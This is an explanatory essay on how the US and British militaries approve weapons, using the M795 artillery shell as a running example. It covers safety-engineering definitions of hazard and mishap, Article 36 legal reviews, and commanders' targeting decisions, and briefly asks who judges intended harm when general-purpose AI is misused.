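# Weapon system safety, legal review of intended harm, and the question this raises for general-purpose AI

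## How a military approves a weapon and controls its use

Weapons approval is the series of decisions through which a military designs, buys and then permits the use of a weapon. Engineers and program managers look for ways the weapon could hurt people by accident, which is called system safety. Military lawyers conduct a legal weapons review to determine whether international law allows the weapon at all. Commanders decide whether to use it against a particular target. The United States documents this process more fully than other countries, mostly in the regulations of the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025.

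The M795, an ordinary artillery shell, is a good case to follow because its purpose is plain. The US Army and Marine Corps fire this 155-millimeter high-explosive shell from howitzers. It carries about 24 pounds of explosive inside a steel body that breaks into fragments when the shell bursts. The manufacturer's data sheet, GD-OTS's *High Explosive Artillery Projectile 155MM M795 HE* (2020), lists a range of 22.5 kilometers and a 100 percent increase in lethality against personnel over the older M107 shell. The shell is meant to wound and kill people, and the manufacturer advertises that lethality as a strength.

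### Safety engineers and the accepted risk

A program manager runs a weapon's design, testing and purchase. Safety engineers support the manager from the first drawings until the military disposes of the last round. They ask what could go wrong in the factory, on a truck, in a magazine (the store where a unit or ship keeps its ammunition) or in the gun. Such an event is called a mishap. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a presentation to a conference of defense engineers, explains that the definition of a mishap in the US military's safety standard depends on the word "unintentional."

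The early M795 shell was filled with TNT, which can explode when it burns or when a bullet hits it. *Common Low-cost IM Explosive Program* (2011), a slide presentation from the U.S. Army office responsible for the shell, reports 17 major munitions incidents since 1926, with more than 600 casualties, over 1,600 injuries and losses above $4 billion. One was the 1967 fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, where burning fuel set off bombs on the flight deck. "IM" stands for insensitive munitions, which burn or break up rather than detonate when struck or heated by accident or enemy fire.

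The Army tests for this in six ways. Testers put the shell in a fuel fire. They heat it slowly, as a fire in the next magazine would. They shoot bullets at it, then fast steel fragments, then the jet of metal an anti-tank warhead produces. They also detonate one shell beside others to see whether the others go off too. The TNT-filled M795 failed all six tests, and the Army needed a waiver to keep such shells in service.

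The program office searched worldwide for a replacement explosive and screened 23 candidates for its artillery and mortar ammunition. For the M795 it chose a mixture called IMX-101, and it added a plug that melts in a fire to let pressure escape. The new shell passed five of the six tests. It failed the newer version of the bullet test, which uses three .50-caliber bullets, though it had passed an older version with one. In the failed test, the shell broke into large pieces in a fireball and threw a plug 31 meters. Testers also dropped shells from 12 meters, cycled them between −51 °C and 71 °C, shook them as a truck would and fired them at maximum pressure. The program also recorded a workplace exposure limit for one of the new ingredients, to protect the people who handle it.

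The first goal on the office's list was to maintain lethality "with minimal or no degradation," and the new shell had to meet the M795's lethality requirements before it could replace the old one. BAE Systems, which makes IMX-101, says in its publicity that the explosive should stay stable under shock and fire while "performing as intended, when needed." In the fuel-fire test, the testers checked for hazardous fragments beyond 15 meters and counted finding none as a success, although a shell that threw so few fragments over a target would have failed as a weapon. Engineers measure the intended harm as performance, and judging whether anyone ought to inflict it is not part of their job.

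Testing never removes every risk, so somebody has to accept what remains. The U.S. Army's *Army Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2023) requires a more senior official to accept a greater risk. Engineers grade each hazard as low, medium, serious or high by how severe the mishap would be and how likely it is, and the whole system takes the grade of its worst hazard. A program manager may usually accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. Only the Army Acquisition Executive, the head of Army procurement, may accept a high risk. A representative of the future users, of equivalent rank, must also formally agree to serious and high risks.

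An Army board on insensitive munitions also gives independent advice. If the safety working group cannot resolve a dispute, any stakeholder may ask the Director of Army Safety for a separate assessment, which the program manager pays for. This stage produces a documented decision by a named official to accept a stated level of risk.

### The rules that limit harm in war

A signature of that kind does not cover the people where the shell lands. The rules that apply to them come from the law of war (also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict), the part of international law that limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Its starting point, according to a 2001 factsheet on new weapons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is that the parties do not have a free choice of means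 and methods of warfare. Four basic rules matter most for a weapon like the M795.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the military ones.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule allows some civilian harm, and it sets no number.
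- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for example by choosing another weapon or another hour, or by giving a warning where circumstances permit.
- **The ban on superfluous injury.** Nobody may use weapons calculated to cause suffering that serves no military purpose. This rule protects enemy soldiers, whom the attacker may otherwise lawfully kill.

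The last rule mainly concerns a weapon's design, so a lawyer can apply it before the weapon is used. The other three usually depend on where the target is, who is nearby and what the attacker knows. This difference in timing is the main reason the legal work on a weapon has two parts, often done by different lawyers.

### The lawyer's opinion

The first part is the legal weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires one for every new weapon. The United States never joined the treaty but conducts reviews under its own policy, a practice older than the treaty. During the First World War, for example, the Army's Judge Advocate General advised that new armor-piercing ammunition was lawful.

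The National Security Law Division, which works for the Judge Advocate General, the U.S. Army's senior military lawyer, now conducts the Army's legal reviews of weapons. The Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) sets the procedure for submitting weapons, including cyber weapons, to the division. The review must take place before the Army fields the weapon, as Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

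The U.S. Department of Defense (DoD, 2017) gave the most detailed public account of the process in its answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. DoD reissued the main directives behind those answers in 2020 (U.S. Department of Defense, *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*), but McKee and Colclough describe the same core questions as current. The lawyer asks whether the weapon, used as planned, is meant to inflict superfluous injury, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether a specific rule prohibits its class.

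DoD generally keeps its legal reviews confidential, but a shell like the M795 would likely pass. Its blast and steel fragments serve a military purpose by disabling soldiers and vehicles. A gun crew can aim it at a military target, and no treaty bans high-explosive artillery shells as a class. The lawyer would not consider whether the shell might explode in a magazine, because the program manager is already responsible for that risk.

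The change from TNT to IMX-101 also shows the separation between safety engineering and legal review. DoD policy calls for legal review of modified weapons as well as new ones. The new filling was a major change for the safety engineers, but a reviewing lawyer would find little new in it, because the program had set out to keep the shell's effect on its targets the same.

The lawyer writes a legal opinion on whether acquiring the weapon would be consistent with international law. The opinion is formally advice, but U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) policy is to comply with international law, so an official who bought a weapon despite a negative opinion would be breaking that policy. The lawyer may also recommend training or rules for the weapon's use, but DoD lawyers generally cannot impose such conditions on their own authority, and the chain of command decides whether to impose them.

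### The commander's order

Suppose an observer reports an enemy mortar team firing from an orchard, with a farmhouse close by. The M795 has passed its safety tests and legal review, but the commander still has to decide whether to fire it here. The mortar team is a military target, so the rule of distinction allows an attack on it. If a family may be sheltering in the farmhouse, the commander has to weigh the harm they could suffer against the value of stopping the mortar fire. Precautions may include looking again with a drone, using a more accurate munition, or waiting until the team moves.

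The commander also works under rules of engagement, which are orders from higher headquarters that set when and how units may use force. These are often stricter than the law. For example, a headquarters might forbid artillery fire within a set distance of houses without a general's approval, perhaps to keep the support of the local population. In its 2017 answers, the U.S. Department of Defense said there are typically reasons other than legal ones for such rules. The rules are written separately from the weapons review and usually cover a whole class of weapons, so the lawyer who checks them may never have seen the legal opinion on the shell.

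Commanders can take these questions to legal advisers, whom DoD policy requires at all levels of command. The most senior operational commanders must also have lawyers review their plans and rules of engagement. Ney (2020), writing as DoD's General Counsel in *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, also lists regular training and the reporting of incidents as parts of the department's law of war program. The commander still makes the final decision, which is an order to fire or to hold fire. Each attack needs a new decision, while the safety acceptance and the legal opinion normally stand for as long as the weapon and its intended use stay the same.

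### Three kinds of harm

The shell can do harm in three ways, and the differences between them explain most of this division of labor.

Intended harm is the harm the attacker is trying to cause, such as fragments striking the mortar team. In the weapons review, the military determines in advance whether a weapon may ever be used to harm people in this way. The commander then decides whether to use it against the mortar team at that moment.

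Harm that a commander foresees but does not aim at is usually called incidental harm. The injury to the family in the farmhouse is an example, if the commander expected it and judged it proportionate. The commander does not want this harm but knowingly accepts it, and is accountable for that choice under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

Unforeseen harm is harm that nobody expected on the occasion when it happened, such as a magazine fire that sets off a stack of shells. "Unforeseen" refers to the particular event, since engineers may well have estimated the probability of such a fire years earlier. Engineers are not responsible for all unforeseen harm. If an artillery observer mistakes a farm truck for a military one and the battery destroys it, the shell worked as designed and the error was in the targeting, so the inquiry focuses on the observer and the commander.

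The division of responsibility between engineers and commanders has also shifted slightly in recent years. In September 2023 DoD amended its system safety standard to define civilian harm and to include measures against it among the requirements that engineers must identify for a new system. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces the change to a DoD action plan on civilian harm, which gives as examples of such measures a way to abort a munition after launch and a warhead with adjustable power. Engineers can therefore give a commander better means of sparing the farmhouse, but the commander still decides how much harm to accept there.

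A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model that answers questions and writes software on request, can also do harm while working as it should. If it competently helps a user plan a poisoning or break into a hospital's computers, it has not malfunctioned, so a search for accidents would not find the problem. In a military, a lawyer and a commander would have to answer for the harm a weapon is intended to do. This raises the question of who judges intended harm when someone uses an AI model to do it.

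## What weapon safety engineers count as harm

Whether a safety engineer records a death as a problem depends on a few definitions. The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) provides them for US weapons. Contractors must use these definitions when their contract invokes the standard, and the department's safety reviews of munitions and lasers also build on it.

### Two words that leave out the enemy

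A hazard is "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" with harmful results. A mishap is the event itself, which causes "unintentional death" or other unintentional harm. Both definitions also cover injury, work-related illness, and damage to equipment, property, or the environment. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability.

The explosive in an M795 artillery shell is a hazard when it is stored where a fire could reach it, and an explosion caused by that fire is a mishap. Killing an enemy mortar team with the shell is neither a hazard nor a mishap, because the gun crew planned the event and intended the deaths. In weapon safety engineering, "risk" means only the risk of a mishap, so engineers have no risk to assess when the shell kills its intended targets, however many people die.

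The standard defines safety itself more broadly, as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury" and the other listed harms, without reference to plans or intentions. Taken literally, this definition would make every working shell unsafe. It has little effect in practice, because engineers grade risk and never measure safety directly. The standard also defines their discipline, system safety, as the pursuit of acceptable risk within limits that include "operational effectiveness." Engineers must therefore preserve a shell's power to kill while they reduce the risk of accidents.

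A draft shown at the 2010 conference of the NDIA, a US defense industry association, defined a mishap as "an unplanned event" that causes harm. In the final text, the drafters moved "unplanned" to the definition of hazard, where, as Rodriguez explains, it emphasizes that mishaps are typically not planned. They used "unintentional" in the definition of mishap instead, where it describes the harm rather than the event.

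The choice matters for the family in the farmhouse beside the mortar team. Suppose the commander expects the shelling to kill them, judges their deaths proportionate and orders it. The attack is planned, but the commander does not aim at the family. The definition of mishap, read alone, might cover their deaths, although a lawyer could reply that a death someone knowingly accepts is not unintentional. The definition of hazard excludes them more clearly because it requires an unplanned event. Engineers start from hazards, so their analysis leaves out incidental harm as well as intended harm.

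These definitions are still in force. DoD amended the standard with Change 1 on 27 September 2023, but none of the changes Hales lists affects the definitions of hazard, mishap, risk or safety. Chris DeLuca and Wil Vega, two officials in the Pentagon's engineering office, reported in October 2024 that a working group had found 62 gaps in the current text. The Air Force would write a fuller revision, MIL-STD-882F, in increments if a DoD standards council approved. In June 2026 a commercial catalog still listed the version with Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the most current.

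### A magazine explosion in the risk matrix

Engineers grade each hazard on two scales. One is severity, which has four categories, from Negligible to Catastrophic. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. An accidental detonation in a magazine is therefore Catastrophic whether it could kill one person or a whole ship's crew.

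Probability has six levels. For a Catastrophic mishap they lead to these results:

| Probability in the life of one item | Risk level | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | The service's head of procurement |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | The service's head of procurement |
| Occasional: likely to happen at some time | High | The service's head of procurement |
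| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | The program executive officer |
| Improbable: so unlikely that engineers may assume it will not happen | Medium | The program manager |
| Eliminated: cannot happen | None | No acceptance needed |

If engineers judge the magazine explosion Remote, the risk is Serious, and the program executive officer may accept it only after the future users' representative agrees. If they judge it Improbable, the risk is Medium, the lowest grade possible for a mishap that could kill, and the program manager may accept it alone.

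It can be hard to distinguish Remote from Improbable. The standard generally treats Improbable as less than one in a million, but the probability depends on whether engineers consider a single item or the whole inventory. Suppose the Army stores a million shells, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of exploding in storage during its life. The expected number of explosions is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. The standard describes every level for both a single item and the whole inventory, and a program must document the numbers it uses.

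Engineers can also lower the grade, and the standard ranks the ways to do so. The first choice is a design or material that removes the hazard. The second is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe, the third is a device that interrupts it, and the fourth is a warning device. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last. Replacing the TNT in the M795 was a change of the second kind, and the plug that melts in a fire is a device of the third kind. Warnings and training cannot move a hazard to Eliminated. A high-explosive shell can reach that level only if its designers remove the explosive.

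The responsible official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, including the crews who fire the first test rounds. Rodriguez explains that under the previous edition, officials accepted risk only once, and only the risk that remained after all the safety measures. Programs then "closed" the hazard and stopped looking for improvements. DoD changed its policy in 2007, and a program must now get the risk accepted again if accident reports show that it is higher than engineers had thought.

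A program keeps a record of every hazard, its grade and its acceptance, but the definitions exclude a shell's intended effect on its target. If the same tables covered that effect, the mortar team's shell would rate Catastrophic for severity because it causes death, and Frequent for probability because a good shell does so often. The risk would be High and the head of Army procurement would have to accept it, while a defective shell that usually failed to explode would get a better grade.

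### The exception for the environment

The standard makes one exception for planned harm by including "negative environmental impacts from planned events" in its definition of mishap. Rodriguez gives the practical reason that this lets environmental specialists use the same method of risk assessment. Much of the harm they deal with comes from routine operations. For example, an artillery unit in training fires on purpose, knowing that the shells will leave metal and traces of explosive in the ground. Without the exception, engineers could use the method to assess an accidental spill but not this steady contamination.

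Under this wording, a shell burst could justify an entry for the soil it polluted but not for the people it killed. However, the foreword commits DoD to protecting the environment only "to the maximum extent practical" within its mission requirements.

The law of war also restricts environmental harm, including planned harm. Articles 35 and 55 of Additional Protocol I prohibit weapons and tactics that the user intends or can expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature. The damage must meet all three conditions, and ordinary shelling rarely comes close. The United States, which never joined the protocol, considers these articles too broad. It has joined the 1976 Environmental Modification Convention, which bans states from manipulating natural processes such as the weather to attack each other if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe.

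Engineers set a much lower threshold for harm. Their severity scale includes even minimal environmental impact, in the Negligible category. But an official of high enough rank may accept any grade of risk in the matrix, whereas no official can waive a violation of the treaties.

### How civilians enter the analysis

The standard covers some harm to civilians. When engineers identify hazards, they must consider effects on "the public," the weapon's intended use, and where troops will use it. They can ask, for example, where a shell will land if its propellant burns unevenly, and who may live there. A round that falls short onto a village is an unplanned event that causes unintentional deaths, so engineers grade it like any other mishap. DoD's policy on autonomous weapons also gives engineers a role in reducing unintended engagements.

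Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm that omits both limiting words. The definition covers the death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects "resulting from military operations during the conduct of hostilities." Effects on essential services, such as the water supply, count "to the extent practicable." Under this definition, the deaths in the farmhouse are civilian harm even if the commander foresaw them and acted lawfully.

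But the amendment did not classify such deaths as mishaps. As Hales shows, it put measures against civilian harm on a list of example requirements, next to insensitive munitions and noise limits. A program must write the requirements that apply to its weapon into the specifications and pass them on to subcontractors. Civilian harm can therefore influence the design, but engineers do not have to rate its severity or probability, and no official has to accept the remaining risk.

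Much of what engineers could do under this heading concerns targeting. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, mention sensors that help troops identify a target, simulations of the damage around it, and databases of places that forces must not strike. DeLuca and Vega also include precision engineering and testing, which concern the weapon itself. For a shell like the M795, a more accurate fuze could spare the farmhouse even if the explosive and the steel body stayed the same.

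The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the mandatory part of DoD's definition of civilian harm adds nothing to the law. The rule of proportionality already requires commanders to weigh civilian deaths and damage to civilian objects. The definition also leaves out objects that serve both civilians and the military, such as a power station that supplies a base and a city, once they qualify as military objectives. The criticism is fair about the list of harms, but an engineering standard applies years before any attack, when a designer has options that a commander does not.

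The policy behind the amendment has since lost much of its support. The Department of Defense's instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which took effect that December, assigned responsibilities across the department for preventing and responding to civilian harm. A center of specialists was to advise on standards, among other things. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff and scrapped a database of records.

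Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the following year. Some of them may have had a stake in the program, and it was expected to help mainly by improving how attacks were planned, so their judgment is weak evidence about weapon design. In August 2026, Rose and Allam reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts and that the reaction might bring back part of the program.

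None of this removed Change 1 from the safety standard. The instruction also cites a 2018 act of Congress, which the Pentagon cannot repeal. A program manager must still identify requirements on civilian harm, but probably has fewer specialists to ask what those requirements should be.

### The British standard

Britain reaches a similar result with different wording. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also known as Defence Standard 00-056, describes "safe" in terms of death, physical or psychological injury, and damage to health. The people covered include "UK MOD employees and the general public." The passage does not explicitly exclude harm to an enemy, and it has no equivalent of the word "unintentional."

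The exclusion follows from the duty behind the standard. Under British law employers, including the ministry, owe a duty of care to their employees, the public and the wider environment. The ministry must make risks to life tolerable whatever the cost, and then reduce them until they are as low as reasonably practicable, which means until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Nobody could apply that rule to the soldiers a shell is meant to kill, who are neither employees nor, in any ordinary sense, members of the general public. It is less clear whether a family living near a target abroad belongs to "the general public".

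Other British documents are more explicit. A Ministry of Defence safety manual covers equipment and services that could cause "unintentional harm." An older naval engineering paper, *Safety Management*, describes military systems as hazardous by design, "but only to an enemy and only where and when intended." This is more exact than the American "unintentional" because it adds the place and the time. An explosion in a magazine, for example, falls outside what is intended because of both where it happens and whom it harms.

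Earlier British practice also treated the weapon's purpose as given. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) required a contractor to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment." A shell's given application is to kill, so the contractor could not question that purpose in the safety case.

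Britain has no equivalent to the American exception for the environment. The 2023 standard covers environmental issues only where they put lives at risk. According to the Ministry of Defence (2019), a separate environmental policy governs the direct effects of munitions on air, water and soil.

### Whether the exclusion is justified

Safety engineers have good reason to exclude intended harm. In a risk matrix, every death counts as a loss and the system that causes the fewest scores best, so the matrix cannot rank weapons by how well they do their job. Engineers designing a shell also cannot know whether it ought to kill the people it will hit, because that depends on who those people are and what they are doing at the time.

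Incidental harm also has a good reason to be left out of the matrix, which is that proportionality depends on the military advantage of a particular attack, and the matrix does not record that. If engineers entered the farmhouse deaths as Catastrophic but Improbable, a program manager could accept them years in advance for every future attack. A commander might then treat the deaths as already approved.

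The objection is that a weapon's design determines some of the incidental harm. The designers decide how far the fragments fly, how accurately the shell lands and whether the crew can reduce its power, while the commander can only choose among the weapons at hand. The lawyer who reviews the shell checks whether it is lawful, but a lawful shell may still endanger more civilians than necessary. Under the definitions of hazard and mishap, engineers don't have to find or reduce that excess danger.

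The environmental exception suggests that safety analysis can deal with some planned harm. DoD extended the method to planned pollution because its environmental specialists could use it. DoD could also ask engineers to estimate how much danger each design creates for people outside the target area, and to justify choosing a more dangerous one, while the commander still decided on each attack. The analysis would still exclude the intended effect, but engineers would be responsible for addressing foreseen civilian harm.

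Change 1 partly addresses this, since a program must at least write down its requirements on civilian harm. But a requirement competes with others, such as range, cost and lethality, and its effect depends largely on what happens when a weapon doesn't meet it. The TNT-filled M795, for example, could stay in service only under a waiver. Neither Hales nor DeLuca and Vega mention a waiver, or an official who would have to sign one, for a shell that endangers more civilians than a feasible alternative would.

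## What the legal review of a weapon decides

Before the military adopts a weapon, a lawyer reviews the harm that safety engineers leave out of their analysis. The lawyer has to determine whether international law forbids the weapon, restricts its use or does neither.

### Article 36, clause by clause

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty rule on the legal review of weapons, is a single sentence. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, by the ICRC specialists Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), cites only one other treaty provision of this kind, in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The states that signed the declaration renounced explosive projectiles under 400 grams and agreed to confer again when science offered new improvements in weapons.

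The duty to review applies to "the study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon. States that design weapons must review them during study and development, while acquisition and adoption also cover states that only buy them. A government that orders a foreign artillery shell must therefore review it, even if the shell has been in service elsewhere for decades. During study, the earliest stage, the lawyer may have only a proposal to examine. An objection causes little disruption at that point because nobody has built a factory, but the lawyer also knows least about what the weapon will do.

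The state must review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare." Lawand and colleagues explain that means are the tools of war and methods are the ways forces use them. For example, a grenade is a means, and dropping it from a small drone is a method. The lawyer has to consider them together, since a tool may be lawful in one use and unlawful in another.

The state must then determine whether using the weapon would break the law "in some or all circumstances." The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so the lawyer need not consider every possible misuse. The state should not adopt a weapon if every use would be unlawful, but it may adopt one with restrictions if only some uses would be. Almost any weapon can be used unlawfully by aiming it at civilians, so the word "some" matters most for weapons with their own rules, such as mines and booby traps.

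The applicable law is the protocol itself and any other international rule that binds the state, whether it comes from a treaty or from customary law, which forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Two states can therefore review the same weapon and correctly reach different answers. A party to the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines, would have to reject such a mine, but the convention does not bind the United States, which never joined it.

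Article 36 does not specify who conducts the review, what evidence it requires or whether anyone must publish the result. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, states must set up some internal procedure, and other parties may ask about it. Lawand and colleagues wrote their guide to help governments settle the remaining details. They recommend an impartial review that draws on several disciplines, but leave each state to decide which authority should run it.

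### The US rules now in force

The United States relies on its own directives. Several of the rules behind the U.S. Department of Defense's 2017 answers have since changed, but the central duty to review weapons remains. The department's directive *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020) requires an authorized attorney to review the intended acquisition of any weapon. A second directive from 2020 requires a review of all new or modified weapons, as McKee and Colclough note in their article for the Lieber Institute. Both directives were still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, in August 2026, the first with a change dated July 2022.

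The services have updated their own rules too. In 2019, the U.S. Army replaced a regulation from 1979. The current one covers development, procurement and fielding, and explicitly includes off-the-shelf purchases and rapid fielding, through which a weapon might otherwise reach troops without a lawyer seeing it. The Air Force issued new rules, *The Law of War*, in 2018. DoD revised its law of war manual, the source of the review questions, in 2023, but the main changes concerned targeting.

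US policy is narrower than Article 36 in that DoD has no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare or military doctrine, although its lawyers often examine a new method when it comes with a new weapon. DoD policy requires the review to happen before the acquisition but does not specify a stage. The Air Force asks for the review as early as possible, including during research. If circumstances prevent an early review, its lawyers must at least finish before anyone uses the weapon in a military operation.

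### How intention makes a device a weapon

These rules apply only once someone recognizes the device as a weapon, and the US services do this by asking what it is for. The Army's 1979 regulation, which the US Department of Defense quoted in 2017, defined weapons as devices that "have an intended effect of injuring, destroying, or disabling enemy personnel" or property. The Navy used similar words. The US Air Force currently defines a weapon as a device "designed to kill, injure, disable or temporarily incapacitate people," or to do the same to property.

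The M795 is intended to kill the mortar team, so the safety analysis leaves out their deaths. That intention also makes the M795 a weapon, so a lawyer reviews it. A fuel truck, by contrast, can burn its crew to death, and engineers analyze that hazard, but no lawyer reviews the truck as a weapon because nobody designed it to hurt anyone.

Together, the two definitions do not fully cover incidental harm, such as the deaths of the family in the farmhouse. Engineers leave it out, and the lawyer considers it only if the weapon would necessarily cause too much incidental harm wherever forces used it. Otherwise, the commander has to judge the harm.

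The definition also excludes some equipment that is essential to killing. The Air Force excludes training devices and launch platforms, such as aircraft and intercontinental ballistic missiles, so its lawyers have to review a bomb but not the aircraft that drops it. The Army's old regulation limited a "weapon system" to parts with a direct injuring or damaging effect, while the Navy's definition included any component the weapon needed in order to operate. A computer that only helped to choose targets might therefore have needed review under the Navy's definition but not under the Army's, a difference that matters for the AI models militaries now buy.

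Software has forced the services to decide what counts as a weapon. The Army's regulation refers to cyber weapons. The Air Force says its cyber capabilities are not weapons, but it reviews them anyway if the user intends them to disrupt, destroy or manipulate an enemy's information or networks. A program intended only to gain access to an enemy's computer needs no review, even though access may be the first step toward destroying what is on it. An update is also exempt if it is necessary to run the program and doesn't change the intended effects.

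A definition based on purpose is easy to apply to an artillery shell but works less well for a device with several uses, because the developer's description of the purpose can determine whether a lawyer reviews the device. The 2020 acquisition directive has a similar limit, since it requires both weapons and information systems to comply with the law but requires an attorney to review only the weapons.

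### What the developer hands over

The lawyer depends on the developer for most of the evidence. The services ask for different amounts of detail:

| Service and rules | What the lawyer receives |
|---|---|
| Army, regulation in force until 2019 | A general description, the mission and the desired effect on the target; tests and laboratory studies are acceptable |
| Navy, instruction of 2011 | A list of all parts and how they work; the crew needed; the exact plan for use; accuracy compared with similar weapons already reviewed; effects on the human body and on objects; test data |
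| Air Force, instruction of 2018 | A general description, including the guidance process; the intended use, such as types of targets; the reasonably anticipated effects, with all relevant tests, computer models and laboratory studies |

The plan for use is usually called the concept of employment. For the M795, it might state that crews fire the shell from howitzers at troops and vehicles, with an observer to correct the aim. The lawyer needs the plan because the same weapon can be used in different ways, and the legal answer can depend on the use. It would change, for example, if the Army proposed to fire the same shell at random into a city.

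Data on the human body matter because one of the legal rules concerns how a weapon injures people. U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) policy generally does not specify what information the lawyer must consider, except that developers of non-lethal weapons must supply data on human effects. A separate DoD instruction requires these developers to assess both the chance of the desired effect and the risk of significant injury. The department-wide rules thus require more medical evidence for non-lethal weapons than for lethal ones, although the Navy asks for such evidence for both.

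In 2003, an international conference of states and the Red Cross called for weapon reviews to include military, legal, environmental and health expertise, and for particular scrutiny of weapons whose health effects are unfamiliar to medical staff. DoD describes its process differently, with legal review as one step in an acquisition process that involves many experts. Under the 1979 rules, an Army lawyer could ask the Surgeon General for more information, but a doctor was not automatically part of the review. This may be enough for a steel fragment, whose effects surgeons have known for generations. A weapon that injures people in a new way is harder to review because a lawyer may not know which medical question to ask.

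### The questions in the US review

The first of the U.S. Department of Defense's (DoD's) three main questions is whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury. DoD applies this to weapons designed to increase injury or suffering beyond what military necessity justifies, so a weapon does not fail this test just because it causes severe wounds. Suppose a designer coated the M795's fragments with a substance that slowed healing but did not disable a soldier any sooner. The lawyer should object to the coating because it would add suffering without a military purpose.

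The second question is whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. One kind of indiscriminate weapon is designed for attacks on civilians. DoD's example is the bombs that Japan attached to free-floating, long-range balloons in the Second World War. Another kind necessarily causes excessive incidental harm, for instance because nobody can control where it strikes. The U.S. Air Force asks the more practical question of whether its forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective.

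Few weapons fail this test, because of the word "necessarily." A weapon may be dangerous to civilians in most towns and still pass if forces can use it lawfully against ships at sea or troops in a desert. The lawyer cannot reject it merely because commanders are likely to use it in towns, unless the concept of employment includes that use.

The third question is whether a specific rule prohibits the whole class of weapon, as the ban on blinding lasers does. The Air Force asks this first, which saves time because a banned weapon needs no further analysis. If no rule prohibits the weapon, the reviewer looks for rules that restrict its use. For example, a treaty on booby traps forbids attaching them to clearly religious objects. If the weapon's concept of employment would allow this, the reviewer should advise on training or procedures to prevent it.

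The services differ on how much else a review should cover. According to the 2017 answers, lawyers should generally check a specific concept of employment against the rules on targeting. The Air Force does not require its reviewers to address legal issues about a weapon's use, though they may mention an issue that could affect the decision to invest. The unit that uses the weapon must do its own targeting analysis. A complete Air Force review could therefore contain little about when the weapon would endanger civilians.

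DoD treats the law on weapons as a set of prohibitions, so a new weapon is lawful unless a rule forbids it, and a state does not have to show that others already use something similar. An unfamiliar weapon can therefore pass review because nobody has yet made a rule about it. The general bans on superfluous injury and indiscriminate weapons still cover it, but they are the hardest rules to apply when little is known about its effects.

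### The 2013 review of expanding bullets

DoD has summarized one of its confidential reviews, a 2013 review of expanding bullets, which flatten or expand in the body and make a wider wound than ordinary bullets. An 1899 declaration prohibits their use in war between its parties, but the United States never joined it, so it did not bind DoD as a treaty. The reviewers, who worked with the State Department, had to decide whether the same ban had become customary law.

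They concluded that it had not, which confirmed the position the United States already held. Having answered the question about a banned class, the reviewers still had to apply the general rule on superfluous injury. DoD considers expanding bullets unlawful under that rule only to the extent that they are calculated to cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewers relied partly on the fact that police forces widely use expanding bullets, which DoD took as evidence that states do not consider them inherently inhumane. There is little question of the bullets being indiscriminate, since a shooter can aim them like any others.

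Police use of expanding bullets shows that states accept the wounds they cause in some circumstances, but it is weaker evidence that states accept them in war. A police officer usually fires at one person at close range, often with bystanders nearby, and a bullet that stops in the body is less likely to hit someone behind. A soldier firing across a field may have no such reason to want a wider wound. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, lists the use of expanding bullets in armed conflict as a war crime.

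DoD also used human rights law unevenly. Its reviewers generally do not consider it, so it would not normally count against a weapon. In the 2017 answers, however, DoD reasoned that if states regard police use of a weapon as consistent with human rights, the weapon is probably also consistent with the customary law of war. The argument is plausible because human rights law usually restricts force more tightly than the law of war does, but it helped only the case for the bullets.

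The review covered expanding bullets as a class, so a particular design would still need its own review. A manufacturer who changed the tip only to make wounds more painful could not rely on the 2013 conclusion.

### A legal opinion compared with an accepted risk

The U.S. Department of Defense included system safety and legal review in the same list of acquisition policies. A program has to satisfy both, but their results take different forms.

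A safety engineer grades a risk, and an official of the right rank may accept it. Legality is not graded this way. DoD describes no procedure for a general to accept a slightly unlawful weapon, and referring the decision to a more senior official would not change the law. If a treaty bans a weapon in all circumstances, the weapon's usefulness cannot justify an exception.

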